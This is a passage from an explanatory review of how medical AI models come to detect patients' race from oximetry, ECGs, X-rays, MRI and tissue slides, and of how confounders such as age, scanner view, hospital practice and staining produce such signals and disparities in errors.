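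The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it only among documents "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version is now a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027, meaning the agency will publish it if resources permit. Even once final, the recommendations would not be legally binding.

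### How the error reaches a prediction

Hospitals use early-warning scores to find patients who are getting worse. In the National Early Warning Score, which is common in Britain, a saturation of 92–93% adds two points and one of 94–95% adds one. Suppose two patients each have a true saturation of 93% and three points from their other vital signs. If the oximeter shows 93% for one and 94% for the other, their totals are five and four. A total of five calls for an urgent review, so only the first patient gets one.

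A statistical model can make the same mistake without any variable for race. In the data from 178 hospitals, true saturation was below 88% for 706 of the 9,734 readings of 92–96%. A model given only the fact that a reading fell in this range would predict a 7.3% risk for everyone. That is slightly too high for White patients, whose rate was 6.2%, and less than half the 17.0% rate for Black patients. More data from the same hospitals would not help, because the prediction is already correct on average.

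Adding other inputs might help if the label does not depend on the oximeter. For example, a model that predicts death could learn that a reading of 94% is more worrying in patients whose other data resemble those of people with dark skin. Information about race would then partly correct a measurement error, but it would still be a poor substitute for an accurate oximeter because skin colour varies so much within each racial category.

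The model cannot learn this correction if the label is a later oximeter reading below 90%, just as a model trained on HbA1c-based diagnoses cannot correct for the G6PD variant. The oximeter will again miss low oxygen in some of the same patients, so an analyst who checks the model against those records may find it equally accurate in both groups.

It is less clear how much harm the error causes. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review, concludes that missed low oxygen is probably more common in Black than in White patients, and that affected patients tend to have worse outcomes. But it found too few comparable studies to estimate how much the missed cases contribute to racial differences in those outcomes.

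The oximeter's error carries very little information about race. In a study of about 151,000 paired readings by Burnett and colleagues, the average error was +0.6 points for Black patients and −0.2 for White patients, with standard deviations of 9.1 and 6.3. If the errors follow bell curves, the AUROC for telling the two groups apart from one pair of oximeter and blood measurements is:

Φ(0.8/√(9.1² + 6.3²)) ≈ 0.53

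A model given only the oximeter reading could not use the reading's error to predict race. Testing whether race can be predicted from a dataset is therefore a poor way to find measurements that are less accurate for one group.

### Smartwatches and electrocardiograms

Many smartwatches measure the pulse with green light, which melanin absorbs more than red light. Heart rate depends on the timing of the pulses, not on a ratio between two colours, so dark skin should weaken the signal without consistently raising or lowering the measured heart rate. However, if a watch discards weak recordings, a model that detects irregular heart rhythms will have less data on people with dark skin. The number of missing recordings could then become a proxy for skin tone.

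Some watches also record an electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity through contacts on the skin. Melanin does not absorb this signal, but ECGs can still differ between groups because of age, chest shape, high blood pressure or the thickness of the heart muscle.

Noseworthy and colleagues (2020) tested whether race affects how well a neural network detects weak pumping of the heart from an ECG. Their sample of 97,829 patients was one of the larger ones in a review by Wang, Emami and colleagues (2025), *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence*. The network performed similarly across racial and ethnic groups, even though race could be predicted from the ECG. Doctors usually confirm weak pumping with an ultrasound scan, so an error in the ECG does not necessarily lead to an error in the diagnosis.

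The result shows that a signal can contain information about race without making a model much less accurate for any group. Other tests are needed to determine whether the model ignores that information. Groups with similar AUROCs can also have different error rates at a shared decision threshold. Suppose that in each group the scores of sick and healthy people follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and sick people score 2 points higher on average. The AUROC is 0.92 in both groups. Now suppose that both sick and healthy people in group B score half a point lower on average than their counterparts in group A. A threshold halfway between the two averages in group A would detect 84% of the sick people in A but only 69% of those in B. The false positive rate would be 16% in A and 7% in B.

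### Heart ultrasound

An ultrasound video shows the size of the heart's chambers and the thickness and movement of its walls, all of which vary with age, sex and illness. Duffy and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict race from such videos and found that their performance depended on confounders, including the mix of ages and sexes in the training data.

Age alone could produce a noticeable signal. Suppose the Black patients at a hospital's ultrasound clinic have an average age of 60 and the White patients an average age of 68, with a standard deviation of 14 years in both groups. Guessing that the younger person in each pair of one Black and one White patient is Black would give an AUROC of 0.66. A network that estimates age from the video, making random errors with a standard deviation of nine years, would still reach 0.63, even if the hearts of Black and White patients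 of the same age were identical.

The signal in this example would disappear if the researchers compared patients of the same age or trained the network on groups with the same age distribution. In a clinic where Black patients were older than White patients, the network would guess worse than chance. Matching by age would not remove differences in blood pressure, which can thicken the heart muscle, or in how sick patients were before a doctor referred them for a scan.

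## What neural networks can tell about race from scans

Age can account for part of a network's ability to predict race from heart ultrasound, but the ability to predict it from X-rays has been harder to explain. The best-known evidence comes from *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), which used nine collections of scans. The three largest are chest X-ray collections from Boston (MIMIC-CXR), Stanford (CheXpert) and Emory University in Atlanta (private), each with between 223,000 and 229,000 images.

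The label was each patient's self-reported race. The researchers included only Asian, Black and White patients. They excluded Hispanic patients because hospitals recorded that category differently, and Native American patients because there were too few. This probably made the task easier than classifying everyone who visits an American hospital, since many Hispanic patients have ancestry from several continents.

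The researchers trained standard image-recognition networks to predict the label from the pixels alone, then tested them on patients outside the training data. For chest X-rays and chest CT (three-dimensional X-ray scans), they also tested the networks on scans from other hospitals. The table shows how well the networks distinguished Black patients from other patients. The figures for CT and mammograms are based on all the images from each examination combined.

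| Type of scan | Images in the collection | AUROC, same collection | AUROC, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 223,414 to 228,915 in each of three | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 198,475 slices from 512 patients | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 10,358 | 0.91 | Not tested |
| Hand X-ray | 691 | 0.87 | Not tested |
| Mammogram | 86,669 | 0.81 | Not tested |

The AUROCs for chest X-rays ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 across all three racial groups. The lowest were for Asian patients at Emory, from networks trained on another hospital's images. A network that relied on a quirk of one hospital's X-ray room should fail at other hospitals, so these results suggest that the networks didn't rely only on local quirks. They could still have relied on practices that American hospitals share, such as using portable machines for the sickest patients.

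Even an AUROC of 0.98 does not make a network reliable for individuals. Suppose that 7% of a hospital's patients are Black, close to the share in the Stanford data, and that the network's scores follow bell curves. If the threshold classifies about 93% of each group correctly, slightly more than half of the patients the network labels Black would not be Black.

The comparison with doctors is less well supported than the networks' results. Gichoya and colleagues describe a "widely held, but tacit, belief" among radiologists that race is almost impossible to identify from medical images, but they do not report testing radiologists on the task.

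### Body build, breast density and disease

If Black patients were heavier on average or had different diseases, a network could predict race by detecting weight or disease. Gichoya and colleagues first tested how well such factors predict race without any image.

| Information given to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
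| Disease labels from chest X-rays | Up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

They then tested the image networks on patients who were alike in one of these ways. Within separate bands of body mass index, the AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99. Among Boston X-rays labelled "no finding", it was 0.95 for Black patients, compared with 0.94 for the whole collection.

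The tests within groups are more convincing than the tests of single factors, because an image contains more detail than a number or a label. The label "enlarged heart", for example, does not show how enlarged the heart is. A network could therefore get more information about race from body build or disease than the single-factor AUROCs suggest.

One result seems inconsistent with the others. When the researchers trained a network on data with equal disease rates across racial groups, the AUROC for Black patients was only 0.75. The main text does not discuss this. If the researchers balanced the diseases by discarding images, the smaller training set could explain some of the drop, but disease might also matter more than the other tests suggest.

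The team also considered the effects of hardship and discrimination on the body. If these build up over a lifetime, race should be easier to predict in older patients. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, gives AUROCs for Black patients of 0.91 at ages 20–40, 0.95 at 60–80 and 0.93 above 80. These figures are little evidence of a build-up, but comparing age groups would miss effects that begin before birth or in childhood and then stay constant.

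No measured factor alone comes close to explaining an AUROC of 0.98, but many weak factors together might. If the factors were independent, about 270 as weak as body mass index would be enough. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible. Their combined model tested only age, sex, disease and body build, so its results don't rule out a combination that includes bone shape, fat distribution and machine settings.

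### What remains after parts of the image are gone

Bone appears bright on an X-ray, so the researchers tried to remove differences in bone density by capping the brightness of every pixel at 60% of the maximum. The AUROC for Black patients was still 0.96 in the Boston data and 0.95 in the Stanford data.

The cap leaves bone in the picture but removes differences among the brightest pixels. On a scale from 0 to 255, the cap would be 153, so two parts of the spine with values of 180 and 240 would both become 153. A rib with a value of 140 would not change, and the outlines of the brighter bones would often remain visible against darker tissue. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check how much bone was left. Their test shows that the networks do not need differences among the brightest pixels, but bone could still contribute to the signal.

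The next tests filtered the images by frequency. A low-pass filter keeps broad changes between light and dark, and a high-pass filter keeps fine texture. Networks trained on low-pass images predicted race well until the images were extremely blurred. Networks trained on high-pass images predicted it well even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. With most of the middle frequencies removed, the AUROC for White patients was still 0.82, according to the preprint. The signal therefore does not depend only on fine texture or only on large shapes.

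Low resolution gave a similar result. In the preprint, the AUROC for Black patients was 0.96 at 160 × 160 pixels, 0.79 at 32 × 32 and 0.63 at 4 × 4. A 4 × 4 image is 16 grey squares, which can show roughly how large the patient is and how bright the exposure was, but no anatomical detail.

The researchers also divided each Boston X-ray into a grid of nine patches. The AUROC for distinguishing White patients from the others barely changed when they removed any one patch, staying at 0.90 or 0.91. They then trained networks on one patch at a time.

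| Position of the patch | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Centre | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The signal cannot come mainly from the small marker that X-rays often have in one corner to show left and right. Hospitals could use different markers for different patients, but the top middle patch worked as well as the top corners.

The patches also seem to contain much of the same information. If they were independent and their scores followed bell curves, combining all nine would give an AUROC above 0.99. Networks trained on whole X-rays from the same collection reached only 0.93 to 0.98 for White patients. Something that affects the whole image, such as the exposure or the thickness of fat under the skin, would produce more of this overlap than unrelated differences in the shoulders, ribs and heart.

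The lungs don't seem to be the main source of the signal, although lung volume differs between groups. When the researchers blacked out everything except the lungs, the AUROC for identifying Black patients fell from 0.94 to 0.74. When they blacked out only the lungs, it fell to 0.85. Both tests used a network trained on ordinary X-rays, so part of each drop may have come from the unfamiliar black areas. Blacking out the lungs also leaves their size and shape visible.

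The evidence on whether equipment explains these predictions is incomplete. Networks trained on scans from a single type of machine, or from a single hospital site, still predicted race well. Gichoya and colleagues add that the Boston and Stanford hospitals each imaged all their patients in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". They did not test this in the main paper, and staff can position patients differently and use different settings on the same machine.

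### Predicting race from grey levels alone

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each of 298,827 chest X-rays to a list of the percentage of pixels in each shade of grey. The list doesn't record where any pixel was, so it doesn't show the anatomy. A neural network given only these lists predicted race with an AUROC of 0.69, and a method that combines many decision trees reached 0.77.

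Gichoya and colleagues had found no signal in the average brightness of different tissues, with an AUROC of 0.50. The two results are compatible because images with the same average brightness can have very different distributions of pixel values. For example, an image with half its pixels at 50 and half at 150 has the same average as one with every pixel at 100.

Burns and colleagues' result makes it less surprising that networks could predict race from small patches and badly degraded images, but it does not show whether the signal comes from the body or the machine. The number of pixels of each shade depends on fat, bone and air in the lungs, but also on the X-ray dose, contrast-adjustment software and the width of any black border. The researchers also examined patients separately by body mass index, age, sex, scanner model and exposure, which can help separate these causes, but each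 factor needs its own comparison and several can vary together.

### Mammograms

Mammograms had the lowest AUROC in the main study, but the figure varied with the network and the data. It was 0.81 in the published paper, but 0.84 in one table of the preprint and 0.91 in another. Khara and colleagues trained another network to predict race, also from Emory mammograms, and it reached 0.95.

Khara and colleagues had more than four times as many training images, and each image had three times as many pixels. Either difference could explain the higher AUROC. Differences between brands can't explain it, because all of their images came from one manufacturer's machines. Those machines included several models, though, and the researchers did not test whether Black and White women had been examined equally often on each one.

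They also tested whether networks trained for another purpose contain information about race. They trained three networks to grade breast density: one on scans of Black women only, one on scans of White women only and one on both. They then froze each network's internal features and trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict race from them.

| Women in the training data for density | AUROC of the race probe |
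|---|---|
| Black only | 0.81 |
| White only | 0.83 |
| Black and White | 0.79 |

The first two networks could not have learned to use race as a shortcut for density, because race did not vary in their training data. Yet their features contained slightly more information about race than those of the network trained on both groups. Features useful for describing breast tissue therefore seem to carry some information about race.

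In the preprint by Banerjee and colleagues, a probe for race in a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays scored 0.86 for Black patients. Khara and colleagues' results suggest that such a probe can succeed even if the network never learned to separate racial groups. The probe's success doesn't show whether the network's diagnoses depend on racial information.

Breast MRI gave a weaker signal in *An Investigation Into Race Bias in Random Forest Models* (2023). Its models used hand-designed measurements, such as shape and texture, and distinguished Black women from White women with about 60–70% accuracy. But the models learned from data from only 200 women, and a neural network trained on the images themselves might have found features that the measurements missed.

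### Studies with weaker or conflicting results

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained a network that predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79). Their 1,296 patients all had acute respiratory failure and came from one Michigan hospital. The same method predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.96 and obesity with 0.91, so the images were good enough to reveal other characteristics. Age alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.61, so the network could have learned little about race from anything else.

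Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the Michigan team's training method was to blame. The team first trained its networks to recognise diseases on the Boston and Stanford X-rays, then retrained them on its own data. A simpler explanation is that the team had too few Black patients. They made up 9% of the sample, which implies only about 75 in the training data and 23 in the test data, while the Boston network was trained on about 5,400. Small datasets can be enough. The hand X-ray network reached 0.87 with 691 images, though nearly half of those were of Black patients.

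*Not So Black and White* (Bachina, Garin and colleagues, 2023), a conference abstract, argues that networks may predict race mainly by detecting other characteristics. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) had reached a similar conclusion about heart ultrasound. Bachina and colleagues trained a network on the Stanford X-rays to distinguish White from non-White patients, then tested it on groups of Boston patients in which race was increasingly correlated with sex or age. In the most extreme test for sex, every White patient was a woman and every non-White patient was a man.

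With no such imbalance, the AUROC was about 0.93. With the greatest imbalance, it fell to about 0.87 for sex and 0.85 for age. Sex and age therefore affect the network's predictions, but the falls are too small to support the claim that such factors are the main source of the signal. A network that relied mostly on sex should have done very well or very badly when race and sex were perfectly linked. The abstract reports a fall of 0.07 to 0.08 for every 10% of imbalance, which cannot be right, because ten such steps would take the AUROC below 0.25. Those numbers probably describe the total fall.

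The abstract tested sex and age separately and did not vary body build, disease or equipment, so its results are compatible with Gichoya and colleagues' finding that no single patient characteristic explains the signal.

### What the networks might be detecting

Ma, Quinzan and colleagues wrote in *AI alignment in medical imaging* (August 2026) that the exact mechanisms "remain unclear". *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes the racial signal in chest X-rays as diffuse and cites evidence that the direction of the X-ray beam is a major contributor.

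In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to describe how two sets of scans differ. They first trained a network to classify race using 15,000 chest X-rays, split equally among Asian, Black and White patients, and it reached about 75% accuracy. They then compared the X-rays it most confidently classified as White with those it most confidently classified as Asian. In the White set, their system reported more implanted drug ports, more breathing tubes in a particular position and more abnormalities. Seven of the ten main descriptions of the Asian set emphasised normal findings.

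Shen and colleagues found that the two sets differed in care and imaging, and they conclude that the network relied mostly on these differences rather than on anatomy. Their experiment does not show that the network used them. Removing the tubes and ports from the images and retesting the network would have been more informative. The system also looked only for differences that its language models could describe from images and radiology reports, so it could easily have missed a slight change in texture or fat thickness. On a test with known answers, its first suggestion was right only 47% of the time.

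In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence because they changed the heart MRI images they studied. They used scans of 218 Black and 218 White UK Biobank participants, all taken on one machine with the same settings. They matched the groups by age and sex, which removes the two confounders that Bachina and colleagues tested.

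| Image given to the network | Accuracy in predicting race |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 96% |
| Whole image with the heart blurred | 91% |
| Outlines of the heart's chambers and muscle only | 74% |
| Image cropped tightly around the heart | 55% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the heart itself gave almost no information about race. The outlines may have done better than the cropped images because they also showed where the heart was in the full image.

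Lee and colleagues then produced heat maps showing which areas influenced the network. The most influential area was the heart in only 6% of images; another part of the body, such as the fat under the skin, in 42%; and an image artefact in 50%. Some artefacts also come from the body. In MRI, for example, skin and fat can reappear as faint echoes elsewhere in the image.

Fat is therefore a plausible source of the signal in these scans. The Black participants had a higher average body mass index (28.6 compared with 26.9), but that difference alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.60. The network may have used the location of the fat as well as the amount, or something else near the surface of the body. Heat maps show where a network finds information but not which property of the tissue it uses. The test group had only 84 people, and fat looks very different on MRI than on X-rays, so the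 result may not apply to chest X-rays. Researchers could test whether it does by matching patients on the thickness of fat at several points on the chest, rather than on body mass index.

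## Scanner settings, hospitals and slide preparation

The racial signal in a scan may come from how staff made the image as well as from the patient's body tissue. Patients of different races often attend different hospitals and departments, which use different machines and procedures that each leave a trace in the image. If a department sees more patients of one race and also treats sicker patients, its trace predicts both race and diagnosis.

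### How a portable X-ray can reveal race and disease

Patients who can stand usually have a chest X-ray with their chest against the detector, so the beam passes from back to front. For a patient who cannot leave their bed, staff put the detector behind the patient's back and use a portable machine to send the beam from front to back. The heart is near the front of the chest, so in this position it is further from the detector and casts a larger shadow.

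Suppose a heart is 13 cm wide. If the X-ray source is 180 cm from the detector and the heart is 6 cm from the detector, the shadow is 13 × 180/174, or about 13.4 cm wide. If a portable machine's source is 100 cm from the detector and the heart is 14 cm from the detector, the shadow is 13 × 100/86, or about 15.1 cm wide.

Machines also differ in how their software turns the detector's signal into an image. A trainee radiologist quoted in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) considered the scanner the main source of variety among chest X-rays, because each manufacturer's software gives the image a different texture.

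The direction of the X-ray beam is linked to the diagnoses recorded for an image. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (Yayan, 2026) analysed 112,104 chest X-rays from a public US collection. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of a label for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) were 3.27 times as high in front-to-back images as in back-to-front ones. The odds were 1.66 times as high for a label of fluid around the lungs and 1.19 times as high for an enlarged heart.

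The collection does not record how ill the patients were, so Yayan could not separate the effect of the technique from that of illness. Magnification should directly affect the label for an enlarged heart, yet that label had the smallest increase of the five studied. Most of the other differences may therefore come from sicker patients, although radiologists could also have allowed for the magnification in their reports.

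In a hypothetical hospital with two equally sized patient groups, staff use a portable machine to X-ray 40% of group A and 20% of group B in bed. The other patients can stand. In both groups, half of the patients X-rayed in bed have pneumonia, compared with a fifth of those who can stand. A network that can only identify whether an X-ray came from the portable machine would distinguish the two groups with an AUROC of 0.60, and patients with pneumonia from those without it with an AUROC of 0.65. If it classifies every portable X-ray as positive, it detects 62.5% of the pneumonia cases in group A but only 38.5% of those in group B, because a larger share of group B's pneumonia patients can stand.

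### Separate thresholds for each view

Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, used two public collections to test whether technical details such as the view (the direction of the beam) affect networks trained to predict race. They did, and the effect partly reflected biases in the original hospital data. Diagnostic networks are known to miss disease more often in some racial groups than in others. Lotter tried to reduce this disparity by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view, which requires no information about the patient's race.

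The hypothetical hospital shows why this can help. Suppose a better network can detect pneumonia within each view. Within each view, its scores for sick and healthy people follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and sick people score 2 points higher on average. The network also adds 1 point to the score of every portable X-ray. If healthy people who can stand have an average score of 0, a single threshold of 1.5 detects 93% of the pneumonia cases on portable X-rays and 69% of the others. Overall, it detects 84% of the cases in group A and 78% of those in group B.

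With a threshold of 2 for portable X-rays and 1 for the rest, the network detects 84% of the cases in both groups. The false positive rate rises from 14% in group A and 10% in group B to 16% in both.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) lists Lotter's results for patients in the Boston collection. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates.

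| Training data and thresholds | Gap in disease detected | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, one threshold | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Boston, one for each view | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| Stanford, one threshold | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Stanford, one for each view | 5.4 | 10.5 |

Separate thresholds closed 45% of the detection gap for the network trained in Boston and 28% for the one trained at Stanford. Lotfinia and colleagues estimate that chance alone would produce a gap of less than 2 points, so the remaining gaps are probably real. The gaps in the false positive rate hardly changed. In the hypothetical hospital both gaps disappear, because the groups differ only in how many patients have each view and how many are sick. The real groups must differ in some other way that affects the scores, such as other machine settings, the severity of disease or the accuracy of the labels.

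### Devices and hospital practice

Shen and colleagues' comparison of X-rays from White and Asian patients also points to hospital practice. Their system, RadDiff, takes 20 images at a time from each set, and a language model suggests how the sets differ. Another model then scores each suggestion by how much better it matches one full set than the other. RadDiff more often found drug ports ending where a large vein enters the heart, and breathing tubes ending about 3.5 cm above the fork of the windpipe, in the White set. Medical staff decide where to place these devices, so Shen and colleagues attribute the differences to institutional habits.

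However, the team used only X-rays that its race classifier had labeled White or Asian with a probability above 95%, so the patients were not typical of either group. If a drug port slightly raises the classifier's estimated probability that a patient is White, ports will be much more common among the patients selected as White than among White patients in general. This selection helps find features the classifier may rely on, but it exaggerates any difference in care.

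Shen and colleagues also suggest that the many normal findings in the Asian set reflect underdiagnosis. But their network predicted race, not disease, so it could not miss a diagnosis. The Asian patients may instead have been healthier. In the Boston collection, from which Shen's team built its benchmark, 34.6% of White patients' X-rays are labeled "no finding", compared with 44.3% for Black patients and 49.9% for everyone else, according to *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022). At Stanford, the share ranges only from 9.4% to 11.7%. Shen and colleagues matched patients by age and sex when they compared survivors of pneumonia with those who died, but they did not match the data for their race classifier.

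### A fracture model that did not recognise fractures

Some early networks for pneumonia and Covid-19 learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from instead of the signs of disease, according to the review *AI pitfalls and what not to do*. Similar clues exist within a single hospital system. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York. They used a network trained on everyday photographs to turn each X-ray into numerical features. Simple models then used these features to predict whether the patient had a fracture, as well as to predict five facts about the patient and 14 about hospital procedures.

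The features predicted all 20 better than chance. They distinguished the two most common scanner models perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, and predicted whether a doctor had marked the request as a priority with an AUROC of 0.79. They predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.78, while a model that used hospital procedures and no X-ray reached 0.89.

Badgeley and colleagues then tested whether the image model was recognising broken bones. For each of the 207 test X-rays with a fracture, they chose an X-ray without one, either at random or from a patient as similar as possible to the one with the fracture.

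| How they chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar hospital procedures | 0.52 |

The last figure is no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The model had predicted fractures from patient characteristics and hospital procedures, not from what a fracture looks like. Matching by age and sex alone would not have exposed the problem. Race was not among the variables, but a study that matches racial groups only by age and sex could also miss differences in hospital procedures.

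Such a model can also lead doctors to count the same evidence twice. A doctor who knows that a patient has just fallen may treat a high score as independent evidence of a fracture, although the score may partly reflect the fall.

In the same test, another hip fracture model, developed in Australia by Gale and colleagues, had an AUROC of 0.99 both before and after matching, although fewer variables were available to match on. The Australian team had twice as many training images and a higher share of fractures (12% compared with 3%), and their system zoomed in on the hip joint at high resolution. Badgeley and colleagues had only 572 X-rays with fractures for training and shrank every image to 299 × 299 pixels, which may have blurred the fractures. A model is probably more likely to depend on hospital procedures when the disease is hard to learn from the images.

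### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. Laboratory staff freeze the tissue or preserve it in formalin and wax, then slice it, stain it with two dyes and scan the slide. The colours depend on the dye recipe and how long staff apply the dyes, and scanners differ in calibration and resolution.

In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) examined slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer, drawn from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection from many hospitals. Neural networks identified which hospital had submitted each slide, with an average AUROC of 0.964 to 0.998 depending on the cancer. When the researchers used only facts about the patients and their tumours, the average was 0.623, so differences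 between the hospitals' patients explain little of the result. Standard methods for evening out stain colours reduced the AUROC but left it above 0.85 for every cancer.

To check that staining could produce such a strong signal, the researchers took slides from 69 patients at one hospital and artificially altered the stain on 23 of them. A network picked out the altered slides with an AUROC of 1.00, and still reached 0.934 after the researchers standardised the slides in greyscale.

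A network's features can show which hospital a slide came from, even if nobody trained the network to recognise hospitals. *Biased data, biased AI* covers 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions in the same collection. Features from a network trained only on non-medical images identified the institution with 70% accuracy, and features from a network trained to classify cancers did so with more than 86%.

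Hospitals serve different populations, so a hospital's staining can also indicate its patients' ancestry. Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict genetic ancestry, splitting the slides into training and test data in two ways. In the first, slides from the same hospital could appear in both sets. In the second, all of a hospital's slides were in the same set.

| Cancer | AUROC for ancestry, hospitals in both | AUROC for ancestry, hospitals kept separate |
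|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Lung (squamous cell) | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Colon and rectum | 0.883 | 0.795 |

For breast and lung cancer, the apparent ability to predict ancestry from tissue slides came almost entirely from identifying the hospital. For colon and rectal cancer, most of the signal remained after accounting for the hospital. That signal could come from the tissue itself or from methods shared by hospitals with similar patients.

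The University of Chicago was the only contributor of breast cancer slides whose patients were mostly of African ancestry. Networks trained on Chicago's slides were more likely than other networks to misclassify its European-ancestry patients as having African ancestry. The comparison included only three European-ancestry patients, but the error is what one would expect if the networks had linked Chicago's staining to African ancestry.

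If the outcome a network predicts varies between hospitals, Howard and colleagues recommend keeping each hospital wholly in the training data or wholly in the test data. They divide the hospitals into three sets, train a network on two and test it on the third, then repeat this until each set has been used for testing. A random division might put most patients with a rare feature into one set, so they use an optimisation method to spread the feature as evenly as possible. The method perfectly balanced 32 of the 58 features they studied. The largest imbalances were all in cancers of the colon and rectum, for which fewer hospitals had supplied slides.

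Keeping hospitals separate lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.069 across the 58 features. Predictions of tumour grade in head and neck cancer did not get worse, probably because grade describes what the tissue looks like. The AUROC for predicting one genetic change in squamous cell lung cancer fell from 0.678 to 0.404, which is worse than guessing. Howard and colleagues caution that results for rare genetic changes can vary by chance.

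Splitting training and test data by hospital keeps a network from raising its test score by recognising hospitals, though it may still learn to recognise them. The split can also hide a real link between tissue and ancestry if that link exists at only one hospital. It cannot detect a shortcut that works at every hospital. Portable X-rays look broadly similar in Boston and at Stanford, so a network that relied on signs that an X-ray was portable could still do well at a hospital left out of its training data.

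### What remains within one hospital

Pooling patients from two hospitals can make racial differences in a model's errors look larger than they are in either hospital. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 diagnostic models on X-rays from Boston and Stanford. When they pooled the patients, the median gap in false positive rates between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 21 percentage points, compared with 12 within Boston and 6 within Stanford. The pooled gap partly reflects differences between the hospitals, because all the Hispanic patients in the test data came from Boston and most of the Asian patients came from Stanford.

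When Lotfinia and colleagues compared only patients from the same hospital who were imaged in the same view, the gaps remained statistically significant in 102 of the 117 models. That number fell to 88 when the patients were also in the same age band. Part of that decline could be due to the smaller groups, which make real differences harder to detect. The researchers did not hold exposure, image processing or the machine constant, so these could still contribute to the gaps.

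Models could also still predict race when Gichoya and colleagues used scans from a single hospital site or a single type of machine, and when Lee and colleagues used heart MRI scans made on one machine with the same settings. Differences in how the scans were made therefore cannot explain the whole signal, at least in MRI.

The view alone is also too weak a clue to explain the chest X-ray results. The AUROC of a yes-or-no clue is 0.5 plus half the difference in how often it occurs in the two groups. For the view to reach 0.98, staff would have to use portable machines for, for example, 98% of one group and 2% of the other. A combination of many settings could come closer, particularly if it also included clues from the body.

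Gichoya and colleagues found that networks predicted race less well, but still better than chance, from digitised copies of the Stanford X-rays. Changing how an image is made can therefore weaken the signal without removing it, although poorer image quality could have the same effect. A cleaner test would compare X-rays of the same patient, since many hospital patients have a portable X-ray while they are very ill and a standing one after they recover. If a network's prediction of race changed between the two, ancestry could not explain the change, although the illness might.

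## Income, insurance and unequal care as sources of the signal

Income and insurance help determine which hospital a patient uses, and therefore which machine makes the scan. They would also affect medical data if every hospital had the same equipment, because living conditions change the body and access to care changes how much of a person's illness is recorded. Clinicians' decisions change the label too, since a diagnosis or a bill exists only if somebody decided to investigate or treat the patient.

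A woman who has lived beside a busy road for decades may have lungs damaged by the air. A model for lung disease should detect that damage, even though it is more common among poor patients. If she could seldom afford to see a doctor, her record will contain few diagnoses, and a model should not treat the gaps as a sign of health. If a doctor blames her breathlessness on her weight and orders no tests, a model trained on doctors' diagnoses will learn to repeat the mistake. All three situations can produce the same correlation between race and the data, so the correlation alone does not show whether a model should use it.

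### Predicting insurance from a chest X-ray

Researchers often use insurance type as a rough measure of income. In the United States, Medicaid covers people with low incomes, Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 or over, and most other people have private insurance. Insurance type is therefore also a clue to age. In the data that Lotfinia and colleagues used, people aged 60 or over account for 81% of Medicare patients' X-rays and 28% of Medicaid patients' X-rays. Most of the insurance gaps within hospitals were no longer statistically significant once age was held constant.

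Jabbour and colleagues, whose network predicted race poorly in a small Michigan sample, also trained one to recognise Medicaid patients in the much larger Boston collection. It reached an AUROC of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.72). Using each patient's age alone as the score also gave 0.70. Heat maps for the insurance network highlighted joints and the edges of bones, much like those for a network that predicted age. Age is therefore the most likely explanation for the insurance network's performance. Because the network could only estimate age, it may have needed other information to perform as well as true age did, but any such contribution is too small to see in these results.

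A network can use even a weak signal of this kind as a shortcut. In another experiment, Jabbour and colleagues made insurance type and pneumonia perfectly correlated in the training data, then tested the network on 1,000 patients in whom the two were unrelated. It diagnosed pneumonia much less accurately than a network trained without the correlation, but still better than chance. Real hospital data would rarely contain such an extreme correlation.

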